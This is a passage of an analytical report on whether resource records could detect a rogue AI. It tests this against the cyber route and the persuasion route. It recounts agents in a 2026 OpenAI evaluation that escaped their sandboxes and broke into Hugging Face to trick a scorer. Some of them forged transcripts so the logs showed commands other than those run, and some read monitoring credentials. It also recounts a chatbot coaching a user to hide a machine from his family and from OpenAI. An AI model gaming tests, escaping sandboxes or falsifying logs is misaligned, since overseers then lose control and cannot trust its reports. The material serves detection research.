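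Investigators can also ask who benefited. Resold model access or a payment to a known wallet suggests a criminal, whereas the accounting agent's loop benefited nobody. Unit 42, a security research group, investigated an intrusion that made parallel calls to several AI models and passed information between agents in structured files. The attacker had also told the agent to write an 80-page report on the victim's security, which a person would want to read. An AI gathering resources for itself might instead leave copies of its weights, new credentials or prepaid servers. A payment to an anonymous wallet is weaker evidence of a criminal, since an AI might hold the wallet or be paying people to work for it.

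A company could also suspend the operator's account, cancel the task and see whether the activity stops. Continued activity alone proves little, because a forgotten machine or a scheduled program can run for months. It is stronger evidence of rogue AI if an agent responds to losing an access key by obtaining another while no person is logged in. A criminal could still have told the agent in advance to do this, so investigators would have to check its instructions again. Suspending the account may warn a capable agent, so investigators should copy the logs first.

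Telling rogue AI from crime, error and waste depends on trustworthy logs. An agent that can edit its own transcript could delete the command that investigators need to see. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

### What resource records leave undecided

Without such evidence, resource records can't distinguish a rogue AI from a criminal who uses the same machines in the same way. Techzine reports that UNC6508, a hacking group linked with China, runs open-weight models on compromised machines to avoid the monitoring on commercial services. A rogue AI might do the same for the same reason, and its accelerator use, download size and electricity use would look the same.

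Cloud account records may not distinguish a human intruder from an AI. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud with a stolen access token, switched on AI services, started machines and requested more graphics hardware. If an AI had taken the same steps with the same token, the provider would have recorded the same events under the victim's name. Resource records also can't show whether an employee verbally approved a job, or whether an agent that exceeded its budget was pursuing an aim or repeating a mistake.

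### Whether the alarms are worth having

One view is that these alarms are too noisy to serve as warnings about AI. If a company could investigate 50 alerts a week, about as many cases as reach Anthropic's human reviewers, the thousand false alarms in the example would take 20 weeks. Staff may also learn to ignore them. METR admitted, according to The Stack, that it was "very acclimated" to strange error messages, many of which did not reflect high usage. ITPro adds that not all users could see on METR's dashboard which requests had been refused for exceeding a limit. METR, which studies dangerous AI, missed a large theft for weeks, partly because odd readings were normal there.

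The opposite view is that theft and waste cost enough to justify investigating these anomalies anyway. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) tested a detector of malicious commands and got far more false positives than expected. It still recommends that analysts sift through them, because tightening the detector risks missing real attacks. If each investigation costs $500, investigating the 176 accounts flagged by both alarms would cost $88,000, which is less than some victims of LLMjacking lose in a day.

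The second view is more convincing for large anomalies. The 2.3% figure makes the alarms look useless only if their sole purpose is to find rogue AI, and investigators looking for other causes could check for it with little extra work. They would need to check whether an agent was active and keep its logs before cancelling the key. A department would also need to be responsible for these investigations. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes Forcepoint's Jyotika Singh as saying that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work.

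But the money saved by catching theft and waste won't pay for a search for very small uses. Ten accelerator-hours, which Redwood Research thinks might be enough for a foothold, cost $10–40. No finance department would spend $500 to explain a charge that small, let alone the thousands of innocent charges like it. A company that wanted to find such a foothold would have to pay for the search as a safety measure.

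## What the cyber route would show

A finance department may never look into a foothold that uses $10–40 of computing, but an AI that gains power mainly by breaking into computer systems (the cyber route) needs more than that. It has to get into other people's machines, use them and keep its access. These steps leave traces in different records at different times. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and the published accounts are detailed enough to work out which records showed signs of the break-in.

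### Five stages of an intrusion

The AI prepares on compute it already has. It may search for leaked passwords, study the target's software and write its tools inside an approved job, so the compute ledger balances and the power readings fit the declared work. A log of the AI's actions could reveal the preparation, but only if somebody reads it.

Breaking into another system takes very little computing. A login with a stolen password uses a fraction of a second of processor time, far too little to affect a utilisation reading or a bill. Firewalls and login records can produce an alert within minutes, although somebody still has to notice it among the routine ones.

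If the AI starts a language model on the idle accelerators of a machine it has broken into, their utilisation jumps at once, but the readings hardly change if it only copies passwords and documents.

As a rogue AI spreads to more machines, defenders get more chances to detect it. If each captured machine independently had a 5% chance of setting off an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be about 50% by the fourteenth machine and 90% by the forty-fifth. Real alerts are less independent than this, because a method that works quietly on one of a company's servers will probably work quietly on the others. Copying a model is more conspicuous, since the 119 gigabytes of weights in Palisade Research's experiment would fill a connection of one gigabit per second for about 16 minutes per copy.

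Long-term upkeep can be the most or least visible stage, depending on what the agent maintains. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) lists the activities that would sustain such an operation, including a network of proxies to hide its traffic and additional copies of the agent. Running copies use accelerators every day, so evidence builds up in the bills and utilisation readings, whereas a stored password uses no compute until somebody logs in with it.

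The ratings in this table are estimates based on the detection methods described so far.

| Stage | Records most likely to respond | Strength of the signal | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation on authorised compute | Agent transcripts and request logs | Weak | Days, or never |
| Entry | Firewall, login and identity records | Moderate | Minutes, if somebody acts on the alert |
| Use of new machines | Utilisation readings, request counts, bills | Strong for running a model, weak for copying small files | Minutes for utilisation, up to a day for bills |
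| Spread | Network traffic, new accounts, new machines | Grows with the number of machines | Minutes to days |
| Upkeep | Bills, utilisation, repeated logins | Strong for running copies, absent for unused passwords | Days to weeks |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI and Hugging Face each published a technical account of the incident. A third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

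OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a target program. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any of its models, and some of these may be impossible. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could all install software from a shared internal package server.

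In May, agents in training runs started leaving each other notes on the package server. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights on the server. OpenAI rebuilt it on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a new message board on the package server, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same investigation, attributes roughly 5% to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

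The accounts differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into accepting unsolved tasks. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither describes an attempt to gain lasting power.

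On 9 July the agents took over an outside sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. At 04:38 on 11 July they got one of Hugging Face's production servers to return confidential data, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on a production server. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access in several clusters.

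Published figures for the length of the attack vary because they start from different events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives four and a half days, from the first recovered action at 02:28 on 9 July to the last at 14:14 on 13 July. Akamai's figure of two and a half days fits the roughly 58 hours the agents spent inside Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face and OpenAI also disagree about when the agents gained full control of the outside sandbox. Hugging Face logged a command with full privileges at 04:01 on 9 July, whereas the first one OpenAI confirmed was at 11:34. OpenAI may have confirmed only a later command. The difference hardly matters for detection, since both times are well before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

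### Who noticed what

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | Signal | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Port sweep on the research network | About a day after agents obtained administrator rights | Staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Outage of the package server under heavy agent traffic | About nine days after the same event | OpenAI rebuilt the server |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Several security signals in combination | At most 58 hours after agents entered production | Hugging Face cut off access |
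| 19 July | OpenAI | Unusual identity-related calls by the package server's accounts | Eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation that day |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same credentials and storage account in both investigations | Nine days after agents entered production | The companies connected the two incidents |

On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, which is a search for open connections across many machines. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and a way into the network, but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain the decision, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe software, so the alert probably seemed less alarming than the same alert from an accounting agent would have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks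 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of this kind.

OpenAI's chronology lists no internal alert between 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and 19 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. (Willison's summary dates this contact to 16 July, but OpenAI's later and more detailed report gives 17 July.) OpenAI learned of its agents' role a week after the attack had ended. The alert came eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access, which is close to the industry estimate of ten days for detecting an ordinary intrusion.

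Hugging Face was faster, although how fast is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorts the company's security readings, and that correlating several signals exposed the break-in. noze's summary of the later timeline instead says that correlation was missing. *The agent was cheating on a test*, a commentary on the same timeline by the security company Anzenna, fits both accounts by saying that the software combined the signals but didn't raise the alert's severity or call the staff on duty. Nobody has published the time of the first alert, so the 58 hours can't be divided between detecting the attack and responding to it. The attack happened mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe alert reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

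Hugging Face could tell from its records that an AI was probably responsible for the attack, but its disclosure on 16 July said that it did not know which model. The answer came from matching account records. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and called the company to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server. Like a payment card used under several customer names, the shared account helped investigators connect the records after the alert, but it did not prevent the attack.

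OpenAI might have noticed sooner by reading what the agents wrote. It claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate itself, after it knew what to look for, and the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards.

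### Records that the agents tried to change

The agents also tried to alter the evidence. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. Some built a tool that made a transcript list one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. These cases were small tests, and the researchers could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

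OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements conflict less than they seem to if OpenAI means that nobody edited the stored log. An unedited log can still be misleading, because it records the command the agent issued and the output it received, and in these cases neither matched what the machine did. To notice the difference, an auditor would need a separate record of the machine's activity, such as data from a sensor on the host or a firewall log.

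Even separate records are at risk if an agent gains enough access. On 19 July, about two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud, including sensor credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI describes no attempt to use those credentials. Its responders began stopping the evaluation about three hours later.

### An attack inside the compute budget

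OpenAI's technical report mentions no unexpected bill, unexplained accelerator-hours or capacity alarm, most likely because the agents' compute stayed within the evaluation's normal budget. OpenAI had started every agent and limited how much compute each could use for its task. The agent that founded the main message board later passed its work to a successor with the same task and a larger budget. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that it did this as its own computing budget ran down. Other agents recruited those with little budget left to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. The agents therefore seem to have treated their limits as fixed and shared out the compute they had.

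This is an inference, since OpenAI's report gives no compute figures. If it is right, neither bulk nor item accounting would have found anything, because every accelerator-hour belonged to an approved job with a real owner. Power and chip readings would also have matched the declared work, because the job was meant to run inference for agents trying to hack something.

The same attack would have been easier to see in the ledger if somebody had run it secretly. Running 700 agents at once on a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 2 to 175 servers, or 16 to 1,400 accelerators, depending on the workload. The hypothetical company's ledger had an alarm threshold of 300 accelerators, so only the heavier workloads would have set it off. OpenAI's models may need more or less hardware.

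A company might instead look for jobs that use an unusually large share of their budget. The agents on the message board may well have stood out, since OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join. They made up no more than about 6% of the agents if OpenAI launched at least 20,000, but their share of the compute was probably larger. However, agents with impossible tasks are likely to use up their budgets whether or not they misbehave. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the set that no model had solved. An auditor who investigated the heaviest users would have found many of the culprits, along with an unknown number of honest agents that had kept working on their tasks.

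One resource signal did appear on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and caused an outage. The investigation that followed uncovered the administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI's report does not suggest that anyone was monitoring the server for excessive use. The load became visible when the server failed, more than a week after the agents gained administrator rights.

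Investigators who followed high spending would also have looked in the wrong place. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used roughly $400,000 of model calls over their six days at OpenAI, or about $2,800 an hour. All of this use was authorised, but the hourly rate was more than twice that of the thieves who used METR's stolen key.

### Traces on the captured machines

The agents rented nothing, so a check on new customers would not have found them. Modal's chief technology officer, whom Willison quotes, said that a customer had published a connection that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. Modal's records of this customer's identity would have been correct. The agents stored files with another company, in the account of a user whose password had already leaked. They passed commands through public services, including file-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself.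 A firewall that blocks addresses with a bad reputation would let such traffic through.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets. noze's summary describes a group of programs across eleven machines that restarted themselves if stopped. This counts as spread, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe any agent running a language model on the captured machines. The control program fetched new instructions every five seconds and returned the results, which takes very little processor time, while the language model kept running on OpenAI's accelerators.

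The files were small as well. The largest that OpenAI names is a test dataset of 731 megabytes, less than a hundredth the size of the model in Palisade Research's experiment. The agents also took source code and a few smaller archives. Transfers of this size would hardly stand out on a platform that distributes models and datasets all day. Hugging Face could still use traffic records afterwards to rule out a bulk copy of its internal database. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests.

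Relying on OpenAI's accelerators also limited the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why the runs ended, but all the central coordinators they had identified were among those that stopped. If OpenAI had known what was happening, it could have ended the whole operation by stopping the evaluation. An AI that wanted to avoid this would have to run a model elsewhere, on accelerators belonging to someone else.

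The agents left one foothold that used no compute. On 13 July they obtained a key that let them create new administrator credentials for OpenAI's package server. Six days later, agents from a different internal model found the key material and the code for using it among the server's stored files, and regained administrator access. Nothing had to run in the meantime, so utilisation readings, bills and power meters could not have revealed the foothold, but a search of the server's files might have.

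### Other intrusions in 2026

Anthropic found its six comparable cases by reviewing past evaluation runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR described Anthropic's incidents as similar to OpenAI's, with agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. A review of past runs can find an intrusion however little compute it used, but only after the damage is done and only if the company has kept the agent's transcripts.

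Staff at OpenAI had observed some misbehaviour directly. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research job used leaked credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform, through which they could reach other websites. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't say that this observation led to any action. It says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise the board's significance in early July, when they were rebuilding the server.

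In the documented cases of misbehaviour by AI companies' own agents, the useful signals have come from network and identity records, an overloaded server and people who read what the agents did. The ROME agent's mining comes closest to an exception because it diverted accelerators from their assigned work, but a firewall exposed that case too. Stolen model calls are different because criminals use them heavily enough to produce startling bills.

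Criminals can also be quick. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. An attacker got in through an exposed programming notebook. What Sysdig believes was an AI agent then took two cloud credentials, used them to get another key and copied data from a database, all in under an hour. The agent sent its requests through 11 internet addresses. Login records could have shown those addresses at once, but billing data would typically have arrived after the intruder had left.

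### When the cyber route becomes visible

Resource records would show signs of the cyber route if the AI takes over new machines, uses them heavily or moves large files. The evidence is strongest when these happen together. An AI that installs a large open-weight model on somebody's idle server has to move about 893 gigabytes and occupy eight accelerators, and the server's owner could notice either within an hour. Taking over new machines is weaker evidence on its own, especially if they already belong to the victim and the AI uses them lightly, as the OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face. An AI able to choose its victims would presumably prefer companies where new machines and large transfers are routine, unless other companies had weaker defences.

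A short intrusion that runs entirely on authorised compute meets none of the conditions. Suppose a company approves ten accelerator-hours for an agent to test some software. The agent finishes in eight and uses the other two to break into a supplier's server and copy a file of passwords. The job ends on time with the right output. The ledger balances, the chips did the kind of work the owner declared, and nobody's bill changes. A few kilobytes have crossed the network, and the supplier may have only one strange login to notice. If nobody notices it, the passwords remain usable until the supplier changes them, and resource records may not show the theft until somebody uses those passwords to run something.

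## Why the persuasion route leaves little trace in these records

An AI that gains power mainly by influencing and recruiting people (the persuasion route) may never need to run anything on a new machine. It mostly holds conversations, which take little compute. A widely used assistant could persuade people in conversations that its developer has already authorised and paid for. If someone it has won over rents a server for it, the host's records will correctly identify that person, and an investigator will learn almost nothing from them.

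### What a million conversations cost

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaders wrote an average of 294 words per message, and the typical conversation on a political issue had six turns. Six such messages contain about 1,760 words, or 2,400 tokens at the usual rate of four tokens for every three words. The model also has to process its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply, and counting that text every time brings the total to roughly 10,000 tokens.

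This is an ordinary length for a chat. *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform* (Lewis, Fellows and Moccari, 2026) reports measurements from a business chatbot that averaged 1,018 input tokens and 674 output tokens per turn. Six of those turns also use about 10,000 tokens, so someone reading a request log that records only token counts would not be able to tell persuasion from customer service.

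One server can hold a very large number of these conversations. NVIDIA lists a benchmark result of 58,913 tokens per second for eight B200s, a newer accelerator than the H200, running the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. That is about 5.1 billion tokens a day, or 509,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. A million conversations would take the server about 47 hours. Renting it for that long would cost between $1,300 and $5,300 at the B200 prices Lewis and colleagues collected in July 2026, which ranged from $3.50 to $14 per accelerator-hour.

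The cost varies with the model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* estimates what a large cloud company would pay to run open-weight models on its own hardware, while Lewis and colleagues base their estimates on average rental prices. The best figure for a commercial model is about 5 cents of inference per conversation. It comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which used persuasive conversations with people recruited through online advertisements.

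| Model and hardware | Price | Cost of a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 on a cloud company's own B300s | $0.12 per million tokens | $1,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on a cloud company's own B300s | $1.41 per million tokens | $14,100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 on rented B200s | $2.22 per million tokens | $22,200 |
| Commercial model | $0.05 per conversation | $50,000 |

All of these are small compared with the thefts of model calls in 2026. The $600,000 of calls made with METR's stolen key would have covered 12 million conversations at 5 cents each. The nearly $1 million that the LLMjacking victim lost in under eight hours would have covered about 20 million.

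A million conversations would use about 377 accelerator-hours, which is also far below the detection limits worked out earlier. The daily alarm threshold in the ledger example was 300 accelerators, or 7,200 accelerator-hours, so the AI would have to hold about 19 million conversations in a day to reach it. Benchmarks run servers at full load, and real conversations would use the hardware less efficiently. If the real speed were a tenth of the benchmark, a million conversations would occupy one server for about 20 days, but detecting a single missing server from the company-wide ledger would take nearly four years.

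Bills and power meters would be no better at revealing the conversations. In the earlier example, a theft of $50 a day could go unnoticed for nearly ten years, and that amount would pay for 1,000 conversations a day. At 10 kilowatts per server, the million conversations would need about 470 kilowatt-hours, which a 300-megawatt site uses in less than six seconds.

### Persuasion inside an authorised assistant

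Those figures are based on the assumption that the AI holds extra conversations, but an assistant that people already use would not need any. OpenAI says that 800 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). OpenAI has approved that service, assigned accelerators to it and budgeted for its electricity.

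Suppose an assistant holds 100 million conversations a day and tries to steer the user in one of every thousand. It would make 100,000 attempts a day, or more than 36 million a year. If each attempt made the conversation 50% longer, total use would rise by 0.05%. Even that increase would not appear in the residual, because it would count as authorised work in the ledger. The customers would be genuine, and the accelerators would be running the kind of inference their owner had declared.

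The copies would not have to coordinate either. If training had given the model a tendency to favour some cause, every copy would share it without any messages between them. Investigators could look for the tendency by reading transcripts, or by asking the model the same questions in many separate tests and checking whether its answers leaned one way. Compute records could at most show which model answered which user.

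In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. The results therefore show what a model can do on request, but not whether or how often an assistant would try this unprompted.

### The persuasion experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, involving 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

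In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by 13.9 points more than the neutral conversation did. Elite debaters, who could prepare in advance and win bonuses of up to £1,000, moved it 6.0 points less than the AI did. After practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at key moments, they were still 4.1 points behind. Professional fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, were 5.9 points behind the AI.

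The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters took about a minute and a half to send about 54 words, while the AI sent 294 almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it lost 4.2 points and did about as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

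Being more persuasive in this way takes only a tiny amount of extra compute. At the price of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the table, the extra text costs less than a cent per conversation. Even the restricted AI, writing about 55 words at a time, moved opinion by roughly 10 points.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. So a conversation that might cost a few cents of compute brought in several times as much for the charity. An AI raising money for itself could in principle cover its own compute costs, though strangers might give less if the money came from their own savings and the cause was less familiar.

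The effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers found no remaining effect on a new donation decision.

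A change of opinion also does not reliably predict what somebody will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by five of the same researchers, reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. If inference cost 5 cents per conversation, each additional signature would have cost about 25 cents in compute.

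### From a changed opinion to power

None of these experiments measured whether an AI gained real-world power. An AI gets nothing useful from a stranger who agrees slightly more with a statement about British policy. It would need people to do things for it, such as lending it an account, approving a job or sending money, and some of them would have to keep helping for months. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment. The participants had also agreed to talk to somebody for 15 minutes and were paid for it.

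Getting people to start a conversation outside a survey is expensive. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, which cost $3.68 each including inference. Their earlier survey experiment had found that about 5% of people were still persuaded five weeks later, so they estimated a cost of $74 per persuaded voter, of which only about $1 was compute. Offering people a $1 gift card lowered the total to $53, and using a paid survey panel lowered it to $48.

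Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with conventional video advertisements costs $100, but their comparison with the chatbot depends heavily on one assumption. They assumed that an advertisement is only 1% as effective in real life as in their survey, while a chatbot keeps its full effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median was 14%, which would put the advertisements at about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The finding that matters for compute records, that inference is a tiny part of the chatbot's cost, holds under either assumption.

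The approach was also hard to scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the version with the gift card, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing that version to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. A rogue AI running such a campaign would therefore leave a much clearer record with the advertising company than with the company hosting its model.

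An established assistant avoids this cost because its users come to it by choice and often return. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. But people who come for help with a spreadsheet may notice if the assistant keeps bringing up politics.

Average effects may also be the wrong measure. A political campaign needs to persuade many people slightly, but an AI seeking a foothold might need just one person who will do a great deal for it, such as someone with administrator rights or a company credit card. The experiments tested short conversations between strangers, so they provide little evidence of how often a long relationship could make someone this willing to help.

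### A real customer with a real card

In at least one well-documented case, a person bought hardware for an AI persona. Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* describes a man from upstate New York, identified by his middle name, James, who came to believe in 2025 that ChatGPT was sentient. He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement, where he hoped to house the chatbot outside OpenAI's control. ChatGPT advised him on what to buy and where to buy it, and coached him as he copied its commands into the machine. James told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. In chat logs he shared with CNN, ChatGPT approved of this cover story, saying it "buys us time".

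James told NPR that he also kept the project secret from OpenAI because he feared the company would shut it down. The episode lasted nine weeks and ended when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had found a dangerous flaw in encryption. At the chatbot's urging, Brooks had contacted government agencies in the United States and Canada.

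Neither case shows an AI pursuing a plan of its own. James now calls the experience a delusion, and he thinks an earlier conversation about sentience had led ChatGPT into a kind of role play. The machine in his basement could not have held ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not release the weights, and the result was nothing like the companion he had imagined. His case shows that a chatbot can draw an adult with a job in technology into spending money, setting up a machine and deceiving his family about it.

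The usual resource records would have contained almost nothing odd. A shop sold a computer to a real customer, his home used slightly more electricity, and OpenAI ran a chatbot for an account holder. Even the long conversations were cheap. If James had sent ChatGPT 200 messages a day for nine weeks, and the model had processed 20,000 tokens for each reply, the total would have been about 250 million tokens, which would cost about $355 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's price.

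Renting a machine would be no more suspicious. Suppose an AI persuades an accountant in Leeds to rent one A100, enough to run a small open-weight model, for about $50 a day. Her passport and card are genuine, and she truthfully says she will use it to run a language model, so she passes every KYC check. The record correctly identifies her as the renter, but it can't show who suggested the rental or whose instructions she follows.

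A recruited employee could do more damage to a company's own accounting. If a job's owner has agreed to help the AI, the job has a valid label and the owner will vouch for it when an auditor asks. A two-person approval rule for large jobs would force the AI to recruit or deceive a second employee.

Recruits are also a weakness for the AI. Investigators can find and question them, and their devices may hold the whole conversation. They talk to friends, as James did, and they can change their minds. Brooks began to doubt ChatGPT when no agency replied to him, and stopped believing it after he asked Google's Gemini about its claims. Once something else has raised suspicion, an accurate identity record could be valuable because it leads investigators to a witness.

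### Persuasion that would show up

Training a model specially for persuasion would leave a clearer trace. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and found that targeted training could increase persuasiveness more than using a larger model. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o.

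Training like this would use little compute. The researchers built their reward model from GPT-4o, whose size is not public, so a model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, serves here as a rough substitute. If each conversation had 2,500 tokens, one pass through all of them would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is around 29 accelerator-hours on an H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed, or a few times that with several passes. The job would not show up in the company-wide ledger, but monitoring individual chips or comparing their use with the schedule might reveal it.

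Collecting the conversations would probably leave a larger trace than training on them. Chen and colleagues estimated that a paid survey panel would cost $2.39 per conversation, or about $135,000 for 56,283 conversations. An assistant with millions of users could gather similar data without paying anybody, if it had some way to observe whether users changed their minds. Using the trained reward model means generating 12 replies instead of one, but an 8-billion-parameter model is small enough to run on a laptop.

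Mass fake accounts would use little compute but would be conspicuous to social media platforms. Suppose an AI runs 10,000 accounts that each post 20 messages a day, and it reads about 2,000 tokens of other people's posts before writing each 100-token message. It would process 420 million tokens a day, about a twelfth of what the benchmark server can produce, at a cost of between $50 and $600 at the prices SemiAnalysis gives for the two models in the earlier table. But the accounts would also need 10,000 sets of email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses that do not obviously belong together. The platforms hold records of these details, while the companies renting out compute do not. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) think sign-up and verification checks could limit how many people even a very persuasive AI can reach.

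Large payments would attract attention from banks. If an AI paid 100 helpers $1,000 a month each, it would spend $1.2 million a year, far more than the conversations that recruited them would cost. It would also need a bank account to hold the money, but a helper could open one, so the AI would not need a forged identity card. A company that rents out servers would see only the helper's card, but the helper's bank could see that somebody else was reimbursing the cost.

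A persuasion campaign is most visible in compute records when it starts acquiring machines. If 50 recruits each rented a server with eight H200s, the AI would have 400 accelerators for $1,000 to $1,600 an hour in total. Each host would see one verified customer. Still, a private person who suddenly spends $175,000 or more a year on a server may have to explain it to a bank, a spouse or the tax authorities. Each machine would also have to download the model's weights. None of this would reveal the months of conversation that came first, and recruits who each rented a single A100 would look like hobbyists.

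### The four indicators on both routes

The smallest visible uses in this table come from the worked examples and experiments above, so they depend on the same assumptions. The evidence ratings are judgements about how well the evidence supports each entry.

| Indicator | Route | Expected signal | Smallest visible use | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Cyber | Busy accelerators with no recorded job, or nothing if the attack runs inside an approved job | About 300 accelerators for a day in the company total; one server if compared with the schedule | Moderate: the limits are calculated, but the published accounts of the ROME and Hugging Face cases mention no ledger alarm |
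| Compute accounting | Persuasion | Nothing inside an authorised assistant; an unexplained job if the AI runs a separate model | About 19 million extra conversations in a day in the company total; one server if compared with the schedule | Weak: arithmetic only, with no known case |
| Cloud account anomalies | Cyber | New machines, new regions, more requests and higher bills | Almost any model use in an account that has none; about $3,000 a day in one that averages $10,000 | Strong for heavy use by criminals, weak for careful use |
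| Cloud account anomalies | Persuasion | Extra model calls if the AI uses a stolen key, otherwise nothing | The same amounts of money, with $3,000 paying for about 60,000 conversations a day | Weak: inferred from thefts with other purposes |
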